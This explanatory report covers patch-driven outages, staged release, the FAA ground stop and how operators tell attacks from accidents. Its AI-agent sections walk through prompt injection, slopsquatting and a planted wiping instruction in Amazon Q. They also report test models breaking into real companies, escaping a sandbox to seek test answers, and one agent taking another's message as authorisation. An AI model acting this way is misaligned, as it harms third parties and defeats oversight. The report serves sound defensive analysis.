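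Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio believes this pressure is already changing how organisations work. He told Information Age that technology managers used to test updates extensively, schedule them for quiet hours and warn customers, but now patch as fast as they can. He doubts that their procedures are good enough for that pace.

### Did patching cause the outages of November 2026?

Seven large organisations had well-publicised failures between 12 and 17 November 2026. Entrepreneur, drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, blamed AI indirectly, saying that AI tools were finding flaws faster than ever and that the resulting flood of fixes had gone wrong. Senator Mark Warner also blamed a rush to patch, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* reported that federal officials attributed most of the failures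 to routine patches and ageing hardware.

The organisations' own explanations support the theory much less. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) reviewed each failure and found only one, at the National Security Agency (NSA), that reporters had explicitly tied to patching a vulnerability.

| Organisation | Its explanation | Was a security fix involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A defect from a July update to its gateway servers, exposed by heavy load | Microsoft's description suggests not |
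| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Unstable old equipment; early findings point to two sites, one of them with a new router | No sign of one |
| Workday | A fault during a test of its backup site | No sign of one |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware systems | Not stated |
| United Airlines | A technology problem | Not stated |
| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |
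| Apple | An internal update | Not stated |

At least four of the seven failures followed a change to software or equipment, but such upgrades may have nothing to do with security. The FAA, for example, grounded flights after its contractor, L3Harris, installed a router at a radio site in Arkansas. The problem seems to have come from modernising an old network, and no patch is known to have been involved. The agency has since paused further installations.

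The NSA case fits the theory best. AI had helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and programmers had issued urgent fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including at the NSA, had not come back as expected after this patching, according to HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*. The agency mentioned only maintenance, and Clayton later told Congress that the cause was "routine upgrades". These accounts are compatible, since routine maintenance may include security patches. The PHP fixes also caused limited outages elsewhere.

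Microsoft's case is harder to classify because the company has not said exactly what its July fix was for. Microsoft traced the trouble to "an earlier network capacity upgrade" and said that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reported that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, said engineers had prepared the fix specifically for the Microsoft 365 gateway servers. It was therefore not one of the hundreds of security fixes that Microsoft sent to ordinary Windows users that month. This evidence suggests that the fix was for capacity or performance.

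Even if patching does not explain most of the failures, their timing may still look suspicious. Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was all coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", as quoted in Financial Express' *America's week of cascading tech outages & blackout rumours*. Figures from Downdetector, a website that collects reports of service outages, suggest the coincidence was less extraordinary than that. Downdetector counts an outage as large when more than 50,000 people in the United States report trouble with one company in a day. Such outages happen a little more than once a week on average, and there were four that week.

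If large outages occurred independently at an average of 1.1 a week, about one week in 40 would have four or more, or one or two weeks a year. In the past year, Christmas week and one week in June both had more than four. Outages may cluster somewhat, but a week like this one is not extraordinary. Mark Giles, whose company owns Downdetector, told Gioino it looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Leaving out the pandemic years, he has seen outages in the United States and Britain become less frequent since about 2022.

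Downdetector's figures do not identify the causes of outages, so they do not rule out the patching theory. Patches could be causing a growing share of outages even as the total falls. Hurried patching might also cause failures indirectly, by taking up time that engineers would otherwise spend testing a router or a backup site. Nobody has published evidence that this happened in the November outages.

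Chris Krebs, who once led CISA, told an American broadcaster that the NSA outage looked very much like a patch or update that had gone wrong. He also expects more outages because organisations are patching faster than ever. He may well be right, since more changes made more hurriedly should cause more accidents. But only one of the seven cases recorded that week supports the theory.

### Releasing an update in stages

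The main remedy is staged release. The vendor first sends an update to a small group of machines, called a canary. If those machines keep working for a set time, the vendor moves on to successively larger groups. If machines start to crash, the system stops the release and automatically restores the previous version, which is called a rollback. CrowdStrike added stages for its smaller files after the 2024 outage.

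If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to one in every thousand of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The fault appeared the next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on the channel it was watching, so a short wait would probably have revealed it. An ordinary rollback still might not have fixed the 8,500, because a computer that crashes during startup may be unable to receive instructions. It would have to keep the old file and restore it automatically after several failed starts.

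In the patching model, releasing a patch in stages leaves the last group vulnerable while the vendor monitors the first, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime. A vendor can limit the danger by putting some of the machines most exposed to attack in the early groups.

Staged release works less well against a defect that appears only under unusual conditions. Microsoft released its July update in stages over several weeks, and the update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. The defect caused an outage only when some servers were out of service, traffic from Teams had moved to the remaining ones, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that these conditions were each normal and that even together they would have been harmless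 without the defect.

If such conditions coincide on one day in 100, a stage that lasts three days has only about a 3 per cent chance of meeting them, and one that lasts three weeks has about a 19 per cent chance. The same calculation applies to the intruder who waits for a safety system to go out of service, except that here the defender wants the rare day to occur.

A longer first stage might still have missed the problem, because if only 1 per cent of the servers had the defect and failed, the others could probably have taken over their traffic. In November all the gateway servers had the defect, so moving traffic from a failed server to the others made them more likely to fail too. Laboratory tests can create heavy loads at any time, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect was less severe.

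Rollback also becomes less useful with time, because it works best when the last change caused the trouble. By November the July update was months old, and rolling back the code was not enough to restore the service.

The system that releases updates can itself be faulty. In September 2020 Microsoft meant to send an update for its sign-in service only to an internal test group, but a latent defect in the staging system sent it straight to customers, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login* (2020). The same defect corrupted the records needed for a rollback, so engineers had to reverse the update by hand. In the Americas, the sign-in success rate fell to 17 per cent.

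Microsoft now wants to deploy urgent security fixes safely worldwide within an hour of detecting a problem, according to internal memos cited in Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage raises questions*. An earlier fix had taken five or six days. An hour could allow four 15-minute stages, which would probably catch a fault that crashes computers almost immediately, like CrowdStrike's. A release that short would miss a fault that appears only during a nightly backup or the Monday morning rush, which a release lasting several days might catch. Operators would still need to be able to delay a fix at plants where an outage would do far more harm than a few days of exposure to attack.

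## What changes when the machine making the mistake is an AI agent?

The defect behind CrowdStrike's 2024 outage was in a specific piece of code, which engineers could correct. An AI agent, an AI model that acts through software tools such as a command line or an email account, can fail even when no line of its code is faulty. Developers train the model by adjusting a huge set of numbers until its outputs are mostly good, rather than writing a rule for each possible input. The model may therefore fail on an input that no tester has tried, and nobody can list all those inputs in advance.

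Small differences in the wording of a request can greatly affect how often an AI model makes mistakes. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 freely downloadable models 270 programming requests designed to trip them up. When a request misspelled the name of a real package (ready-made software that other programs can use), the models caught the mistake 86 per cent of the time. When a request gave a plausible name for a package that did not exist, they wrote code for it anyway 94 per cent of the time. Phrasing a task as routine work instead of a question raised the rate of such errors by 21 percentage points, so a tester who tried only questions would have overestimated the models' safety.

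An attacker can deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a slightly altered input, called an adversarial example, can make a model misclassify it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that variants of simple, known attacks have regularly broken published defences. Developers can retrain a model on the inputs that fooled it, but many similar inputs may still work, so retraining is a much less certain remedy than patching a software bug.

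### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the day's email:

1. An attacker sends the worker a message that contains, among ordinary text, an instruction to forward private files.
2. The agent's software fetches the message and adds it to the model's input, next to the worker's request.
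3. The model generates the agent's next action from everything in that input, and may treat the attacker's sentence as part of the job.
4. The agent's tools carry out the action with the worker's permissions.

The attacker needs neither the worker's password nor a bug in the email program.

A buffer overflow also lets data determine what a program does next. A programmer can prevent it by checking the length of the input, because the memory reserved for data has a fixed size. A language model, however, receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to prioritize the user's request, but some inputs will still override that training. They also can't forbid an agent to follow any instructions in documents, because a user may ask it to follow the installation steps in a file.

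Coding assistants are exposed to this problem because they read many files that their users did not write. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, acknowledged that a malicious file could make two of the company's assistants run certain commands without asking the user for confirmation. This could happen only if the user had a chat session open and deliberately accessed the file. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise the commands.

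Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

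Two defences against prompt injection worked much better against known attacks than against attacks adapted to them. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an automated search that adjusted its attempts to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with such defences and without them.

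These figures describe the worst case, so they do not mean that nine out of ten real attempts at prompt injection succeed. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the model. The worst case is the relevant one for an agent that reads messages from strangers, because an attacker can keep trying, and small chances add up, as they did for the patient intruder at the chemical plant.

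### Software that does not exist

A model's mistakes can also give an attacker a way in. Programmers install many of their packages from public registries to which anyone can upload, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. Usually the installation fails and the programmer looks for an alternative. But a criminal can ask the same model similar questions, note which names it invents, and register one of them with malicious code inside. The next programmer who follows the recommendation installs that code. Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this practice in April 2025, according to Nesbitt (2025).

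Bar Lanyado had already shown that people would install such packages. He published a harmless one under a name that models repeatedly invented, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months, as Willison reported in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Some of those downloads may have come from security scanners, which download new packages automatically.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how often models invent package names. The researchers took questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, generated others from descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7 per cent did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones.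 Only about 7 per cent of the outputs contained an explicit install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code or the task required. The rates therefore depend partly on the answers to these follow-up questions.

An attacker needs a name that the model will invent again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and repeated each one ten times. The same name reappeared in all ten repeats in 43 per cent of cases and in none of them in 39 per cent.

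Newer models still invent names of software packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models from four companies and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages did not exist. The best model in the 2024 study had a rate of 3.59 per cent, so the lowest rate has barely changed. The one open model in the new study did about as well as the commercial ones, although smaller open models may still do much worse. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a criminal who registered one of them might catch customers of several AI companies at once. The registries' rules protect some of these names.

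Few people seem to have taken this opportunity so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1 per cent), and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov had accidentally left his list of 104 shared names public, but this had no detectable effect on registrations. Somebody registered only one of those names, and the package was empty. However, the models also recommended at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had removed.

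Dasu and colleagues found far higher rates because their requests already contained the false name. For non-existent software and features, the smallest models went along with the request 88 per cent of the time and the largest 61 per cent. Larger size helped much more with impossible tasks, such as meeting two contradictory requirements, where the rate fell from 84 to 32 per cent. This makes sense because a model can work out that two requirements conflict, but it cannot tell by reasoning alone whether someone has published a package.

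A model can look up real packages before it answers. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this reduced the average share of invented Python packages from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent. Dasu and colleagues also recommend checking names against the registry. This works while a name is unclaimed, but Spracklen and colleagues point out that it fails once a criminal has registered the name. A careful programmer might still notice that the package is a day old and has no other users, but has no chance to do so if an agent installs packages without asking.

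### A destructive instruction in Amazon Q

In July 2025 an attacker planted a destructive instruction in Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers add to their code editor. A human error made this possible. Amazon's automated build system held a credential with inappropriate permissions, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker used the credential to add code to the assistant's public source files, and the release process automatically included that code. It was added on 13 July, reached customers on 17 July and was discovered on 23 July, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*.

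In the planted text, the attacker told the assistant to return the computer almost to its factory state and delete files and cloud resources. The attacker relied on the assistant to choose the destructive commands and run them with the programmer's permissions, whereas ordinary malware contains the commands itself. Unlike in the email example, the instruction arrived inside the assistant's own software, which a user has more reason to trust than a stranger's message.

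Amazon said that the planted code did no harm because a syntax error, a violation of the programming language's rules, kept it from running. As with the reversed addresses in Kyiv, a mistake in the attacker's code seems to have protected the victims, though this error may have been deliberate. BeyondMachines reports that the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", which would not have required deleting anything. Either way, Amazon's checks let the instruction through to customers.

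### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find secret information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. The models then treated real systems as part of the exercise.

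Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this led to a break-in. The models write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could also see how each model interpreted its situation.

| Model | Action | Effect | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the system was real, but continued |
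| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package under a name mentioned in the fictional company's instructions | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's infrastructure | Considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that everything was simulated |
| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to that company's systems | Stopped |

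In the Mythos 5 case, the model did what a slopsquatter does. The fictional company's setup instructions told new employees to install a package that did not exist, and the model registered the name. The malicious code got into a security company, which was not the model's target, through a scanner that had installed the new package to check it for malware.

OpenAI's case was larger. It was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether they can exploit software flaws. The models had reduced safeguards and ran in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They got out of that environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also obtained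 credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Several human errors contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that OpenAI had never seen a model solve, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models rarely gave up. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised, unauthorised message board. OpenAI had also accidentally made its models more likely to tamper with their surroundings, because some training exercises rewarded them for reaching the right result that way.

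Staff had chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after an alert, the staff on call traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

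The intrusion did not improve the models' scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They had read a public description of the test and inferred that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. The agents spent days breaking into Hugging Face because of this inference, but OpenAI's version of the grader did not make that check.

Prompt injection depends on a weakness that also appeared here without a human attacker. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. Other agents read the message board and refused to take part.

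### Does an attack need intent?

Under the 2004 taxonomy, a fault is malicious only if a person introduced it to cause harm. According to the two companies, nobody did that here, so the break-ins were accidents. But Hugging Face had to deal with intruders who had stolen credentials and copied private data. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calls the event an "accidental attack" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Unlike Morris, who meant his worm to enter other people's computers, the staff who ran these tests did not intend any break-in.

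Some see the incidents as ordinary accidents of configuration and management. Anthropic considers its own closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). It points out that the models had received false information about the internet and got through an open connection. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classifies the case as a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

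OpenAI's later experiments offer some support for this view. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. If these settings can make that much difference, ordinary means may prevent many such events. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and a hostile person trying to get around the settings might get past them more often than a model acting on its own.

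The opposing view is that the incidents belong to a new category. OpenAI calls its own incident the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A conventional program that gains internet access by mistake does not start looking for companies to break into. The misconfiguration explains how Anthropic's models could reach real systems, but a full explanation must also cover what they did there, including why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

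Each view fits one case better than the other. Anthropic's models probably would not have harmed anyone if the test environment had been properly sealed, so configuration explains much of what happened. OpenAI had restricted its models' access, but the models found previously unknown flaws that let them out. Press accounts can blur this difference. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that Claude models "broke out" of their test environment, but Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. Both companies have an interest in how people describe these events, though OpenAI gave investigators from METR and Redwood Research access for an independent report.

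An AI agent that fails to reach its goal one way may try others, as a human attacker would, until it finds a weakness that redundant controllers share. An engineer who draws an attack-fault tree to calculate risk should therefore treat a misdirected agent as an attacker, even if it has no malice and investigators would later call the event an accident.

An agent of this kind differs from an enemy in some respects. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent there "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). An agent looking for test answers has no reason to wait, as a saboteur might, until a break-in would do the most harm. But it might disable a safety system that stood in its way, and the threat of prison would not deter it.

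Companies can also count these events more easily than attacks by strangers, because they run the agents themselves and can keep the records. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. That figure is a poor guide to the rate for an agent that pays invoices or adjusts valves, because Anthropic had told these models to break into something and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The rate may also change with every new model. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern but show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

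## Can operators tell an attack from an accident while it is happening?

When a system starts to fail, its operators often have to act before anyone knows whether the cause is an accident or an attack. The best first action may depend on the answer:

| First action | If the cause is an accident | If the cause is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the computer | Often restores service | May destroy evidence in memory, and the intruder can return the same way |
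| Restore a backup | Recovers damaged files | May bring back the intruder's software if the backup is too recent |
| Replace a sensor that gives odd readings | Corrects the readings | Changes nothing if the intruder alters the readings after they leave the sensor |
| Disconnect from the network | May cost operators their view and control of healthy equipment | Can shut the intruder out |

Mistaking an attack for an accident, or the reverse, can prolong the damage. The Triton attackers stayed in the Saudi plant's systems for two more months after investigators attributed the first shutdown to a mechanical fault. A company that mistakes a fault for an attack might keep a working system offline for days while specialists search for a nonexistent intruder.

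### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, air traffic controllers in much of the United States began receiving unreliable radar data and radio signals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. It was the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years and the longest since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

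The trouble began at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing an ageing copper line there with optical fibre. The work included installing a new router, a device that directs data between parts of a network. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford described what happened to a House subcommittee on 1 December, as reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*:

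1. On 21 October a technician tried to install the router, failed, and suspended the work.
2. He came back on 13 November. The main fibre line had a fault that he did not know about, and this kept the router from configuring itself properly.
3. He "forced it through", in Bedford's words.
4. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network.

The FAA's older equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. That is 200 to 250 a second, which is low by modern internet standards. A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier, started to flood the network at the same time.

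The instability affected both primary and backup lines and reached 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and that the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. L3Harris eventually stabilised the network by blocking traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. Eastern Time, almost five hours after the trouble began.

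Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. Over three days the disruption contributed to more than 18,000 cancellations and affected over 1.5 million passengers, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

### What officials knew that weekend

Officials at first feared an attack by another country. The White House activated its Situation Room, and the director of the FBI, the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department joined a conference call (Ma, 2026, *FAA telecom problems that triggered the ground stop were so alarming*). Their suspicion was reasonable because October had seen so many cyberattacks that it became known as "Black October", and Iran had threatened to retaliate in cyberspace for the American war against it.

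That night Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said investigators had looked for a claim of responsibility, suspicious talk online and "footprints" of an intruder in the systems, and had found none of them. He still would not rule out an attack or a rogue AI, according to The Tribune's *No evidence of cyberattack or rogue AI in FAA outage*. Bedford was more confident the next day and said everyone had concluded it was "not a cyber issue". Ma (2026) reports in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have hit the FAA* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said on Sunday he did not think it was an attack but would share any contrary finding from the FBI.

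The missing signs were weak evidence against an attack. An activist may want credit, but a government that hopes to avoid retaliation has reason to keep quiet. Finding no traces of an attack was stronger evidence, although a few hours is a short time to search a national network.

Duffy also pointed out that the system recovered once the FAA had taken the faulty site offline. This showed where the flood came from, but not why. Disconnecting the router would also have worked if an intruder had taken it over. The timing was better evidence of an accident, because the trouble began on the day a technician was struggling to install that router. But the second router, in Texas, had been in place for weeks, and two distant sites failing together could also look like a coordinated attack. When an interviewer raised the possibility of sabotage, Duffy called the technician a "good American patriot",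 which was an opinion about the technician's character rather than a finding. He acknowledged that the FAA did not yet know the root cause.

Uncertainty about intent probably did little to lengthen the outage, because isolating the two sites was the right response to either an accident or an attack. Finding the sites took longer. An FAA employee helped to identify El Dorado as the apparent source only hours after the trouble started, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Cisco, which made some of the network's routers, found in a review that L3Harris had prolonged the problem by detecting it late. Similarly, in 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted air traffic, and the system that should have warned engineers about overloaded routers failed.

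### The dispute over routers and logs

By early December the FAA and the companies were treating the failure as an accident, but they disagreed about who was responsible. The new routers came from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), and their messages had overwhelmed Cisco's routers.

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse |
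| Cisco | L3Harris put routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, when they are better suited to its centre |
| HPE | The router worked as L3Harris had configured it |
| Bedford (FAA) | L3Harris installed the router badly on a faulty line, which exposed a design flaw in the network |
| Duffy (Department of Transportation) | The router was sound, but L3Harris configured and placed it wrongly and did not monitor the network adequately |

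These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Duffy and Cisco both accept that the two makes of router can work together if somebody integrates them properly, so "incompatible" and "misconfigured" may describe the same problem. Bedford's account adds the faulty line and the decision to continue. Each party also has a reason to favor its own version. L3Harris billed the FAA $950 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion, partly to replace the L3Harris network sooner.

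The remedy also caused confusion. L3Harris said it had asked the router manufacturer for a software change, but HPE said it had received no such request. L3Harris probably asked Cisco, as Hindustan Times reports.

The dispute over the network logs matters most for telling an attack from an accident. Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had refused to hand over its records from the day of the outage. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports L3Harris's reply that FAA officials had been reading the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements could be true if officials could read the logs there but not take copies.

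Logs are often the best record of which machine sent what, and when. An agency that does not hold them must rely on its contractor for evidence to rule out an attack, even when the contractor may be at fault. Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. He conceded that the FAA's own oversight had fallen short, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

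### What an accident shows an attacker

Rahmanan (2026) argued in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up* that a sophisticated attack would have been less disturbing than the official explanation, which was that people who only wanted to keep the network running had stopped American aviation by mistake. An attack would at least have suggested that stopping it took expertise and determination.

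The accident showed attackers that a fault at one or two remote sites could disrupt radar and radio across most of the country. The backup lines did not prevent this common-cause failure. An attacker would normally have to study the network in secret to learn this, but it is now in congressional testimony.

However, the technician had permission to be at the site and to connect equipment to the network. An outsider would have to get that access first, and the accident does not show how hard that would be. The accident also gave the FAA a chance to act before an attacker did. The agency turned off broadcasting on about 60 similar routers and suspended further installations. That deals with the known route, but the older equipment that could not cope with the flood is still in use, and L3Harris has yet to make most of the more than 3,600 planned router replacements.

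Even when operators correctly identify an outage as an accident, it can expose them to attack by removing a defence. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for roughly 20 per cent of websites, by its own estimate. When its network failed on 18 November 2025, some customers bypassed it to keep their sites available, and so lost the filter that had been blocking attacks. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security (2025) that several well-known sites had done this for about eight hours, and that criminals watching a site would probably have noticed. He said one company he worked with saw a huge increase in logged traffic and was still working out how much of it was malicious.

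### Accidents that looked like attacks

Cloudflare's own engineers had at first made the opposite mistake. They suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers flood a network with traffic. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), confirms this and explains what misled them.

A change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate entries. Cloudflare used the results to build a file that helps recognise automated visitors, and the duplicates made the file too large for the software that read it, which crashed. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and only part of the database had the new permissions, so the network sometimes received a bad file and failed, and sometimes received a good one and recovered. Prince calls this pattern very unusual for an internal error.

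Cloudflare's status page then went down too, by coincidence. Because another company hosts the page, an attack on both Cloudflare and the page seemed plausible. Engineers also had recent attacks in mind and wondered whether this was the next one. Cloudflare had publicly reported stopping floods of 5.6 and 7.3 terabits per second, as a column in SC Media recalls.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. By 13:37 the engineers were confident they had found the cause, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. It is not clear how much of the delay came from suspecting an attack, because the engineers also spent time on a storage service that was failing only as a result of the original fault.

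Intermittent failures had raised similar suspicions long before. On 15 January 1990, a switch in AT&T's long-distance telephone network reset itself after a minor fault. The messages it sent after restarting triggered a bug in neighbouring switches, which also reset and triggered the bug in others. All 114 switches ran the same recently updated software. Roughly half of the calls failed for about nine hours. Bruce Sterling's *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992) recounts that some people suspected hackers, but the cause was a programming mistake in the update.

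### How much is a warning sign worth?

Bayes' rule shows why a sign as striking as a failed status page can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of outages are attacks, and that a certain warning sign appears in 60 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of accidents. Out of 1,000 outages, the sign would appear in 12 of the 20 attacks and 98 of the 980 accidents. Since only 12 of the 110 outages with the sign are attacks, the probability of an attack when an operator sees the sign is about 11 per cent.

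The sign is six times as common in attacks as in accidents, yet the outage is still about eight times as likely to be an accident, because accidents are so much more common overall. A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability of an attack to about 42 per cent, but only if the two signs are independent, and often they are not. For example, a status page may fail during any large outage because so many people are trying to read it, so its failure adds little to what the engineers already know.

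The starting figure of 2 per cent matters as much as the signs, and it can change from week to week. Clayton County's water outage, whose cause was still undetermined in August 2026, happened on the day that other utilities began to report attacks on their controllers. If 30 per cent of outages at similar utilities that week were attacks, the same warning sign would make an attack 72 per cent likely instead of 11 per cent. If the sign were absent, the probability would still be 16 per cent. But if Clayton County did not have the kind of controller the attackers were looking for, 2 per cent might have been the better starting figure.

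### A Bayesian network for floodgates

Operators have many clues to combine, and some of them depend on each other. A Bayesian network is a diagram that links causes and clues, with a table of probabilities for each link, so a computer can update all the probabilities together. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021) built one in *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*.

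Their example was a floodgate whose sensor reports the wrong water level. The gate's computers rely on this reading, so a false one could leave the gate open during a flood. The operator should replace the sensor if it is broken, but a new one will not help if an attacker is falsifying the reading.

The network has three layers. The middle layer represents whether the main cause is an attack or a technical failure. The top layer contains conditions that make one or the other more likely beforehand, such as poor maintenance or easy access to the sensor. These conditions are used to replace the single figure of 2 per cent with one that suits the particular floodgate. The bottom layer contains the warning signs that an operator might observe or test afterwards.

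Tests can be much more informative than signs an operator happens to notice. Suppose the probability of an attack is 11 per cent, and a technician then cleans the sensor. If cleaning corrects the reading in 70 per cent of technical failures but appears to do so in only 5 per cent of attacks, a correct reading afterwards reduces the probability of an attack to less than 1 per cent.

The researchers relied on safety and security experts to build and validate the model, but the experts validated only which factors belong in the diagram and how they connect. The probabilities are the experts' estimates. The model is therefore a reasonable way to organise an investigation, but there is little evidence yet of how often it would give the right answer. It is also designed to identify one main cause, so it suits cases where a sensor is either dirty or hacked better than cases where an intruder waits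 for the sensor to break.

### Should operators assume an accident first?

Operators are often advised to assume that an outage is accidental until there is evidence of an attack. If only 2 per cent of outages are attacks, a team that always says "accident" will be right 98 per cent of the time. The assumption would have been correct for both the Cloudflare and FAA outages.

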